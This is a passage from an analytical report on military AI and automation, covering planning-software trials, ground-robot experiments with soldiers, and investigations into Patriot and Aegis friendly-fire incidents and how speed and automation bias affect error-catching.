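Generating viable plans is also only one of the 13 decisions. If software made each decision correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time. Later steps might correct some earlier mistakes, but they could also build on them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

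The Air Force has since begun to join the steps together. In May 2026 it ran an experiment that combined several companies' tools. Officials told DefenseScoop that early trends resembled their previous successes, but the data analysis was not finished. The Air Force is also making its scenarios less predictable. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes rules of engagement that change during the battle and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Ohlund said the work focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. The less predictable scenarios address a weakness of the 2025 trials, but the Air Force has published no viability figures from them.

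Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on DASH for the Air Force, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently. DASH 3 can't confirm this, because its published scores don't cover plans that people chose or edited with a machine's help, only those made by machines or people alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, and DASH 3's 97% for machines against 48% for people would be an extreme case of such a gap. But judging a plan may be easier than writing one, so Frost could still be right.

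### Planning in seconds, and a decision in three minutes

The U.S. Army makes an even bolder claim about speed in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), that COA-GPT could cut planning "from days or hours to seconds". It took the program to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin in California. In this version, leaders at several levels can draw on a shared map to show the software what they want, which should leave less room for misunderstanding than typed instructions.

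The Army has not said how long planning took in the exercise, what share of the plans staff accepted, or how the results compare with those of a staff working by hand. The claim also compares the time taken by a whole planning process with the running time of a program. People still have to read, brief and rehearse the plan, and leaders at Fort Irwin gathered for a rehearsal two days before the exercise began.

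More evidence may come from the Army exercise described in *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026), which had more than 9,700 participants, with observers and assessors collecting information. The organisers allowed much more "free play" than in earlier, strictly controlled experiments. This makes the exercise more like combat, but makes it harder to tell whether the software, the unit or the day's events produced a result. An officer quoted in *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026) said the event let the Army evaluate how quickly data moves across its new command network and how this helps commanders coordinate. A fast network is valuable, but it also spreads wrong data as quickly as correct data.

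Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero made a similar claim in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) about a targeting drill during African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco. Staff in Agadir used Maven, which finds objects in video and now also combines battlefield data for commanders. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit hundreds of miles away to strike. "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours," Leonguerrero said of one decision. "We did it in three minutes."

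The three-minute figure may well be accurate, since the officer had just watched the drill. The figure of two or three hours is an estimate of how long the same decision might have taken in the past, and nobody ran the drill the old way for comparison. Better radios, a rehearsed scenario or a simpler chain of approval could explain part of the difference. Leonguerrero also gave no figure for how often such decisions lead to the right target.

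### A wrong position, from the screen to the guns

A hypothetical example shows how a mistake in a plan can affect soldiers who never saw the plan. An infantry company moves two kilometres forward into a wood. Jamming blocks its position reports, so the command network still shows it at its old location. A drone then spots enemy vehicles 300 metres from the wood, and a staff officer asks the planning software for ways to destroy them.

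The software calculates that the nearest friendly unit is more than two kilometres from the vehicles and ranks an artillery strike first among its options. The program has calculated correctly from the data it received, so this is not a hallucination. The other options use the same position and may be just as dangerous.

The staff officer checks the strike against a digital map, which takes its positions from the same network and also shows the company two kilometres away. This is like a person checking a machine's work by looking at the same infrared picture. The commander sees a safe distance and a sensible target, and approves the strike.

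The artillery battery receives coordinates, a type of shell and a number of rounds. The gunners cannot see the target, but they can check that it is in range and that they have copied the coordinates correctly, and both checks pass. If the shells fall short or wide, they land on the company in the wood.

The company's commander knew where the company was. A radio call, if any channel still worked, or an observer with a view of the wood could have caught the mistake. A label showing that the position was 50 minutes old would at least have given the staff officer a reason to ask. In a planned attack, the company's commander would probably have exposed the mistake by describing the route in a back briefing. Madison and colleagues blame missing briefings for part of the confusion at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where units relied on radio instead of meeting face to face and an American A-10 attack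 aircraft mistakenly attacked US Marines.

If a spreadsheet understates how much fuel a fighter burns, the software may choose a route that is too long, and staff who trust the spreadsheet will approve it. But the pilot can see the problem on the fuel gauge and turn back. That keeps the pilot fairly safe, though the infantry who expected air support have to fight without it. A planning error is more dangerous when the unit carrying out the plan has no way to see it, as with the gunners and the company.

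### How speed affects the chance of catching an error

Suppose jamming delays the report of the company's correct position by a random time that averages ten minutes. If staff take 19 minutes to produce and approve the strike, the correction has an 85% chance of arriving first. That chance falls to 26% if they take three minutes, as in the Moroccan drill, and to 10% if they take one. The slower process gives other people time to report something that doesn't fit, even if nobody is especially careful.

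Speed also prevents some errors. If a plan takes 19 minutes to make, the positions it relies on may be out of date by the time it is finished, while a plan made in one minute uses fresher data. Fast planning helps when the network is accurate but the units are moving. It hurts when the network is already wrong, which jamming makes more likely. Delay can also kill people directly, for example if the enemy vehicles are already firing at the company.

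Staff could use some of the time they save to check the plan. If the software takes one minute and a radio call to the company takes two, the strike is ready in three minutes instead of 19, and the call removes the most dangerous error. But commanders have to insist on the call, because the experiments on automation bias suggest that people in a hurry will often accept what is on the screen. Checking ten plans at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the DASH 2 staff needed to write three by hand, so it makes more sense to choose one plan and check it properly.

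The checker also has to know what to look for. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he would by default send an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without putting the crew at risk. Software could save lives by suggesting the satellite. But Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. An operator without that training would struggle to notice if the suggested satellite wasn't due to pass overhead until the next morning.

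## What trials with robots in combat units report

Unlike planning software, which stays in the command post, an armed robot moves and fires among friendly soldiers. The US Army has been testing such robots in its units since at least 2020. Most accounts of these trials describe how the units worked and what officers thought, and only a few include measurements.

### Who does what in a robot platoon

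*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes an experimental platoon that the Army took to Project Convergence Capstone 4, an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2024. Of its 18 infantry soldiers, four ran the headquarters, five flew drones and nine worked with ground robots.

The main ground robot was the Origin, a load carrier that engineers had converted to carry sensors and weapons, usually a machine gun on a remotely operated mount. Each of the platoon's three Origins had an operator and a team leader who also served as gunner. Two more soldiers ran unarmed four-legged robots, which searched buildings. When those robots weren't needed, their operators could fly small drones to view places the Origins' cameras couldn't cover. A sergeant directed the Origins' fire much as a squad leader directs machine guns, and the platoon leader decided where all the robots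 went.

This is mostly remote control and requires many people. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which DARPA tried giving the machines a much larger share of the work. An operator received a tip about a simulated enemy and sent four ground robots to look. One scouted ahead while the other three waited. The robots drove and detected targets themselves, but a person had to approve the simulated rocket they fired at a target about 300 yards away.

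The operator in DARPA's Fort Knox test had far less to do than an Origin crew, but also fewer ways to notice a mistake. An operator who only receives a robot's detections may not know about a friendly vehicle that someone driving the robot might remember passing. Serving soldiers were not due to join until a later round, so the test is evidence about the robots, not about how a unit would use them.

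### How far back the operators sit

The drone crews at Capstone 4 stayed behind the leading troops. The operators of the four-legged robots sometimes went into buildings with the lead squad, because the squad needed to know at once what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs. The robot went first, but its operator was still in the assault and had to work a controller at the same time.

Robotic combat vehicles are larger, and their operators ride in a crewed vehicle behind them. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024) reports that at Fort Irwin one control vehicle carried a driver and two pairs of soldiers, with each pair controlling one robot. The control vehicle had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots on open ground to keep the radio link, and that range could shrink to 500 metres among trees or buildings.

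If an enemy missile team is hiding a kilometre beyond the robot, the control vehicle could be three kilometres from the team on open ground but only 1.5 kilometres away in a wood. The wood also hides the vehicle, so the shorter distance isn't always more dangerous. Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman, who had just left the job of setting requirements for these robots, said control vehicles within range of cannon or anti-tank missiles were "very vulnerable". A single hit on a control vehicle would endanger five soldiers and leave two robots without operators.

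One remedy is to relay the signal through other radios. Young and Winstead report that ground robots could work further away when a drone relayed the link, though an enemy who shoots down the drone also cuts the link to the robot.

Satellites solve the range problem but add delay. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programmes, wanted to keep the delay to about 250 milliseconds or less. Beyond that, an operator in a control vehicle moving at 20 mph may overcorrect the robot's steering, and a shot may miss and hit something else. At that speed a robot travels about 2.2 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the operator sees it about two metres behind its actual position. Dean said this wouldn't matter in most tactical situations, but it could be dangerous for an infantryman walking two metres in front of the robot.

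### When the link drops

Distance, obstacles and jamming can all break the link. Young and Winstead warn that a unit's own radios, drones and robots can jam one another unless someone plans which frequencies each will use. Robots also have to share network capacity with everyone else, and Norman said the Army could not reserve a whole section of its network for them.

Neither Breaking Defense nor Young and Winstead report how often robots lost contact at Capstone 4, or what the robots did next. Designers have three obvious options for a robot that loses contact, and each puts different people at risk.

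The robot can stop. This is usually safest for the soldiers behind it, but a stationary robot is an easy target and may block the only road. Someone may also have to go and fetch it.

A robot that loses its control signal can retrace its route until the signal returns. This may restore control without anyone's help, but the robot will drive towards the soldiers who followed it. At 20 mph, it would cover 500 metres in less than a minute.

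The robot can also continue to a point that the operator chose earlier. This keeps the attack moving, but nobody can redirect the robot if friendly troops have moved into its path. In Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*, Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, then head of the Army's office for rapid prototyping, says the Army doesn't want "a robot wandering off the battlefield" or an enemy taking one over.

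The weapon needs its own rule for a lost link. If a person must approve each use of force, the gun has to stop firing when the link drops, even if the robot can still drive. That protects friendly troops and civilians from an uncontrolled weapon, but soldiers halfway across a street would suddenly lose the covering fire they were relying on.

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) reports that soldiers who advised Army researchers on armed robots asked for emergency stops and a display of the system's status. An emergency stop that relies on the robot's radio link would not work if that link failed. A button on the robot would still work, but someone would have to walk up to a malfunctioning gun to press it. In March 2025 the researchers still listed override functions, and targeting displays that account for communications delay, as future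 work.

### Why four robots needed a third control vehicle

In 2020, the U.S. Army controlled four robots from two vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado. Brig. Gen. Richard Coffman, who ran the vehicle modernisation effort, called the robots' ability to identify enemy positions "exceptional" but wanted better precision, according to the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*. MilitarySpot's *soldiers stress test the robotic combat vehicles* reports that the Army concluded three technologies had to mature before teams of soldiers and robots could improve a unit's reach and effectiveness: a dependable control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement. The control link was still a serious problem at Fort Irwin in 2024.

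The 2024 trial, called RCV Pilot-24, used stand-ins for the planned robots and again began with two control vehicles for four robots. Shephard Media describes plans for the trial to run through two large force-on-force exercises at Fort Irwin, with the robots fighting alongside the resident opposing force. In the Army's own report, by Lacdan, Brig. Gen. Chad Chalfont, who led the Armor School, said that a cavalry troop's exercises in July had shown that the platoon needed a third control vehicle. The troop then used three control vehicles for four robots at Fort Irwin in September.

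Some accounts overstate how many control vehicles the robots needed. The subheading of Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) gives three control vehicles for every two robots, but the article itself and the Army's report give three for every four. With five soldiers in each vehicle, going from two control vehicles to three raises the total from 10 soldiers to 15. The 15 is an estimate, because the Army didn't say how many soldiers each vehicle carried after the change.

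| Trial or plan | Ground robots | People controlling them |
|---|---|---|
| Origin platoon, Capstone 4 | 3 armed, 2 unarmed | 8, plus a section leader |
| Robotic combat vehicles, early 2024 plan | 4 | 10, including 2 drivers |
| Robotic combat vehicles after Pilot-24 | 4 | About 15, including 3 drivers |
| DARPA test at Fort Knox | 4 | An operator to assign the task and approve firing |

Chalfont said the third vehicle was needed to operate effectively "and to operate across different nets", meaning separate radio channels. The soldiers may have been struggling to drive and shoot, in which case better autonomy should reduce the number of operators. If they were instead struggling to talk to each other and report to their commander, a robot that drives itself will help much less.

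The evidence is one general's summary of what one cavalry troop learned. It doesn't compare the number of missed targets, delayed reports or lost robots with two vehicles and with three, so the need for more operators is plausible but unmeasured.

Robots can still reduce casualties when they need more operators. Suppose four robots replace four scout vehicles, each with a crew of four, and each scout has a 10% chance of becoming a casualty in a given fight. The 16 scouts would suffer 1.6 casualties on average. If operators further back each have a 4% chance, 10 of them would suffer 0.4 casualties and 15 would suffer 0.6. Even with the third control vehicle, then, the robots would prevent about one casualty per fight. That benefit would disappear if the operators' risk rose to nearly 11%, which might happen if the enemy learned to ignore the robots and target the control vehicles.

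The robots' advantage comes almost entirely from distance, because the number of soldiers near the front has hardly changed. The Army hopes AI and better navigation will let one soldier run many robots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2024). In 2023, an Army engineering director quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘The simpler, the better’* said the immediate question was whether one operator could manage two. The crews at Fort Irwin had two soldiers for each robot, not counting the driver.

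### Controllers and workload

Soldiers' comments can mislead, but they have influenced the design of the controls. DefenseScoop reports that officials were surprised when elaborate controllers like Formula One steering wheels proved less popular than a laptop, keyboard and mouse. One operator said he played the video game War Thunder every day and could control several robots the same way.

Cheng (2025), in *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers*, tested whether soldiers do best with the controls they like. Twenty active-duty infantry soldiers (average age about 24) tried eight controllers at crew stations in an Army laboratory. They used seven to drive through an obstacle course and five to shoot at 20 stationary targets, one at a time.

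One controller, labelled C3, did well at both tasks. Soldiers using it finished the course faster than with C4, and had fewer collisions than with C1 or C4. In gunnery they defeated the targets faster with C3 than with C8, although they preferred C8. They fired about the same number of rounds with each controller, with no significant differences.

Twenty people are enough to show that preference and performance can differ, but probably not enough to choose a controller. Seven controllers make 21 pairs for each driving measure, and at the usual 5% standard about one of those pairs would appear to differ by chance, unless the researchers corrected for this. C3 did well on several measures, so its results are less likely to be pure luck. The soldiers also sat still, shot at targets that didn't move, and did one task at a time. Cheng recommends follow-up tests that add fatigue and conflicts between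 what soldiers see and what their bodies feel, as when the control vehicle turns left while the robot on the screen turns right.

The latest workload evidence comes from an Army Research Laboratory study dated September 30, 2026, which Military Times describes. Thirteen soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation, operating a formation of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a next-generation aircraft and a shared supply of small drones against a human-controlled opposing force. The researchers found that the soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate, and that their subjective workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

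Subjective workload is how hard people say they are working. A stable rating is good news if the soldiers were also spotting as many threats and making no more mistakes, but people can keep their workload steady by neglecting part of the job. An operator given a second video feed may still watch only one and feel no busier. Counts of missed targets and shots at friendly units would make the ratings much more informative, but Military Times reports no such figures.

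Practice may also have hidden some of the extra load if the harder missions came later, when the soldiers had more experience. Testing a second group on the hard missions in its first week would show how much of the stability came from practice. The 13 soldiers also worked in one formation, so their coordination is closer to a single observation than to 13.

The study showed that such a formation was workable in the conditions tested but not, as Military Times points out, that an operational brigade could manoeuvre autonomously. It also doesn't contradict the 2024 finding that four robots needed three control vehicles, because the soldiers in the simulation had only two robotic combat vehicles and didn't have to deal with broken antennas or real trees.

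Mezzacappa lists a separate Army study that compared three crew layouts with different roles and access to screens. The study recorded how the crews performed and how they rated their workload, the two measures needed here, but her presentation gives no results.

### Whether the robots took the first contact

Young and Winstead claim considerable success for the Capstone 4 platoon. They report that its drones destroyed entire platoons and armoured vehicles before soldiers fired a shot, and that its ground robots drew enemy fire away from people. They also say much work remains to toughen the ground robots, power them and control them at a distance. The platoon trained against an opponent free to choose its own tactics, so the claims are more credible than if they came from a scripted demonstration.

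The claims still lack a comparison with attacks made without robots. To learn how many soldiers the robots saved, the Army would need to have the same unit attack the same position several times with and without them, against equally skilled opponents, and count the simulated casualties. Repeating the attacks would also show whether the effect wears off. Enemies may well shoot first at an armed robot when they have never met one, but with experience they may learn to hold fire and wait for the infantry.

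The Capstone 4 article reports that soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often opened fire before the ground robots could make first contact, which worked against the platoon's purpose. A soldier who sees an enemy has good reasons to shoot, especially if he isn't sure the robot has seen the same man. But shooting reveals his position, and the enemy can then aim at people as well as robots.

More reliable robots alone wouldn't fix this, because soldiers must also know what the robot is about to do. *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a RAND study sponsored by the Army, observes that building a cohesive small unit is hard even when every member is human. It notes that soldiers in the best units can recognise a comrade in the dark by silhouette and gait, and that good staffs learn their commander's style over time. RAND expects armies to learn from civilian uses of AI, but says those lessons will need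 substantial adapting.

RAND's point about familiarity implies that a week's training is too little. Young and Winstead say soldiers became proficient with the equipment in about a week and mastered it, including troubleshooting, in about two. But those times are for learning to operate the machines, while the rifle platoon that fired too early had to learn when to leave the shooting to someone else's robot.

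At Capstone 5, in March and April 2025, forces practised retaking Fort Irwin from an imaginary enemy. Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* reports that ground robots led the charge onto the base, but only after the enemy's defences had gone down. Attacking in that order is sensible, but it makes the exercise a weak test of robots as the first to meet an enemy. Lt. Gen. David Hodne of Army Futures Command said the Army kept finding more uses for robots, though this is his impression and not a measured result.

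Soldiers also flew small drones at Capstone 6, the July 2026 exercise where U.S. Army researchers tried their planning software. *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the exercise covered more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, with allies from Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Borgeson wrote during the exercise and gives no results for robots.

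Allied armies have taken part in other American trials. British, German and Dutch units helped assess prototypes in the experiment that preceded Capstone 4, though Young and Winstead don't report those units' results separately. Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise* reports that soldiers from 12 other NATO countries joined a US-run exercise in which robotic trucks carried supplies, reducing the number of soldiers needed for transport. American troops also learned that enemy robots might weaken a unit before it meets any human opponents. Both are official claims, and an exercise run by the US Army is little evidence of how another army would organise or restrain its robots.

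### The risk to soldiers beside the robot

An exercise that shows how well a robot draws fire may not show whether it is safe to stand next to. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report data they collected from 114 soldiers at six events and describe how the Army separated people from danger.

In the force-on-force exercises, units manoeuvred against each other by day and night for three weeks. They used simulated munitions, which could not kill, so soldiers could be close to the robots and drones. At the live-fire events, drones dropped training rounds over static targets and an armed four-legged robot fired live rounds at practice targets. No event combined live rounds with a moving opponent.

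Keeping live fire separate from exercises with soldiers nearby was the right way to run the trials, but it leaves a gap in the evidence, because the danger to those soldiers comes from combining the two. A force-on-force exercise can show that an operator mistook a friend for an enemy, since the simulated shot still counts as a hit, but not how often a burst of real fire would stray into the next squad when the robot hits a rock.

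The live-fire events also ended early. The drone trial stopped when all three drones were broken. The armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers adjusted its sights and finished a round of practice. The numbers are small, but these observed failures are more informative than a general's praise. They also show that soldiers would need to know what to do with an armed machine that has stopped working.

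Young and Winstead say that Capstone 4 included the Army's first battalion-level live-fire exercise with a human-machine force, but they give no minimum distance between people and the robots. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers the crews' performance and trust during live gunnery in the 2020 trial, but not the risk to infantry on foot nearby.

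Minimum distances limit what a clean safety record can show. Suppose a unit completes 300 live-fire runs without an injury, with soldiers moving beside the robots as they would in combat. By the earlier rule of thumb, the injury rate is probably below 1% per run. If everyone had instead stayed 200 metres behind, the record would not show how safe it is to move beside the robots, even after another 3,000 runs.

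The Army could narrow the gap without endangering soldiers by placing instrumented dummies where soldiers would normally be, running the assault with live ammunition, breaking the radio link at random moments, and counting the hits and collisions. The results would be incomplete because dummies don't panic or run the wrong way, but each run would combine conditions that the current trials keep separate.

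### Supplies, casualties and stuck robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses ground robots in war, often for tasks other than assaults. Military Times cites an analysis by two retired US soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, who point to robots that carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Most of the robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. Military Times concludes that their use shows the value of shifting dangerous work to machines, but not that fully autonomous formations are ready for combat.

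These tasks suit robots partly because they don't require the machine to tell friend from enemy. An unarmed supply robot that takes a wrong turn can lose its load of water or ammunition, but it can't shoot a comrade by mistake. American planners have looked for similar tasks for robots. Dean suggested to Breaking Defense that early robotic combat vehicles could lay smoke to hide soldiers, and an industry source suggested using them to clear minefields. In July 2026, the US Army chose four companies to build robots that can breach obstacles and minefields under fire, and it plans to assess a unit equipped with them in early 2027.

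Remote operation changes who is exposed to danger. Soldiers are much safer when a robot carries ammunition for them along a track watched by drones. The operator may also be somewhere safer, but must stay within range of the robot or a relay, and an enemy can sometimes trace a radio signal to its source. A robot can also evacuate a wounded soldier when sending stretcher-bearers would be too dangerous, but the soldier may travel with nobody to stop the bleeding.

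When supply robots get stuck, the soldiers who recover them take on a new risk. In a hypothetical month, a unit needs 100 supply trips. If two soldiers make each trip, that is 200 individual journeys into danger. If robots make the trips and 20 get stuck, sending three soldiers to recover each one means 60 journeys. That is 70% fewer, but the reduction in risk is smaller if a recovery is more dangerous than a delivery.

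Recovering a stuck robot may well be more dangerous than a supply journey, because the enemy can expect people to come to it and freeing it takes time. If each recovery journey were more than about 3.3 times as dangerous as a supply journey, the unit would lose more soldiers with the robots than without them. A commander can avoid this by abandoning stuck robots that carry only supplies, so a cheap robot is safer for soldiers than an expensive one they feel obliged to save. The commander can't apply this rule when the robot is carrying a wounded soldier.

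Real breakdown rates would make this calculation much more useful. In 2025, researchers surveyed units that had received the US Army's own robotic load carrier, the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport. They combined 80 responses into 48 company-level data sets, but *Army Reserve Researchers Conduct Comprehensive Study to Shape Next Generation Robotic Mule* (An, 2026) gives no breakdown rates or other findings.

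## What accident investigations found

Armies rarely publish how often their machines go wrong, but they usually investigate when a machine kills someone on their own side. An investigation can reconstruct what each person saw, which part failed and what the crew believed at the time. The most complete records are from air defence, where software has classified targets for decades.

### A British Tornado, March 2003

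Patriot is a US Army missile system. Its computer classifies objects that its radar detects, partly from their flight paths. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's approval to fire, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Their crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters such as Patriot's.

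On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

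The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery's misidentification of the Tornado was the immediate cause but not the only one.

The computer's criteria were one contributory factor. Programmers had made them broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Like a low threshold, broad criteria protect the battery against unfamiliar missiles but put friendly pilots at greater risk.

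The Tornado's IFF had also failed. Ground crew had checked it before engine start and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Aircrews had a procedure for coming home with a broken IFF, but this crew had no reason to use it because they didn't know theirs was broken.

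Coalition aircraft used two IFF modes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but its Mode 1 codes were not loaded. The Ministry of Defence lists the missing codes as another contributory factor, because a second mode gives a friendly aircraft another chance to identify itself. Mode 1 may not have helped this Tornado, though, because if the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, the aircraft could not have answered in either mode.

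The crew also lacked information about the wider airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. With more information, they would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but it counts from the Tornado's classification as a missile to its destruction, which includes the interceptor's flight. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had really been a missile, and the U.S. Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little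 practice at spotting false alarms.

### A US Navy F/A-18, eleven days later

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before a Patriot battery fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

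On 2 April the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing*, Ding's study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of the missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

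The Defense Science Board and Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) both describe this as a case of Patriot classifying an aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later account, the computer generated a false target rather than misclassifying the F/A-18, and the interceptor then hit the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. If that is right, a perfect IFF would not necessarily have prevented the launch, since the false track had no aircraft on it to answer.

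The standby arrangement had also created a new danger, because returning a launcher to ready now meant both preparing it and firing at whatever the computer had already chosen. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned the Army against the automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also criticised Patriot training and doctrine.

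Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows how a false alarm can endanger the machine's operators. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

After a battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This made pilots safer but left troops on the ground more exposed to ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can get approval to fire. By luck, Iraq fired no more of them at areas the batteries were defending.

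### Why the crews trusted the computer

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised against using the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident and then reduced its crews' experience and training. Anecdotal reports from 1991 described near misses with friendly aircraft, but there was no shootdown to make the Army reconsider. The Army's board later criticised "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training built on rote drills.

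The job would have been hard even for better-trained crews. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley also supports more control, but he considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, and he doubts that people can reliably watch a complex automated system and step in at the right moment.

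These positions are compatible if operators get better information as well as a veto. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the operators had been in touch with someone who knew that two British jets were on their way home.

The Army has made some of these changes. Patriot training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and students learn how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

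Making the operators slower or more sceptical is also risky. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, consider air defence too complex to run without automated support, because threats approach so fast. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. It is unknown how many soldiers would have died otherwise, but in February 1991 a single Scud that a Patriot battery failed to intercept hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

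The Dhahran failure, unlike the shootdowns, came from a timing error in the software. The error grew the longer the computer ran, until the battery could no longer track incoming missiles precisely enough. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

### How Aegis differs

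Many US Navy warships carry Aegis, a counterpart to Patriot that combines radar, computers and missiles to track and engage threats. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence how it fights. Aegis is more adjustable, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). Crews write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that set how the system treats each kind of contact. For example, a captain could allow automatic fire at very fast, low-flying missiles but require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. A separate switch can block firing altogether.

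This helps when different contacts call for different amounts of caution, but much less when the crew has misidentified one.

In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the airliner climbing. Crew members misread the data and reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The Patriot crew in 2003, by contrast, believed a wrong classification.

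The display may have contributed, because it showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, told Ding in an interview that he had argued heatedly for an indicator showing the direction of altitude change.

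Another possible cause is confusion over track numbers. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft landing far away. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received the altitude of the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner's. Investigators have not settled which explanation is right, and both may have played a part.

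### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group of ships, which was fighting Yemen's Houthi movement in the Red Sea. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group and had returned to the Red Sea a few days earlier. It also took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on 21 December, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes extensively from the Navy investigation released in December 2025.

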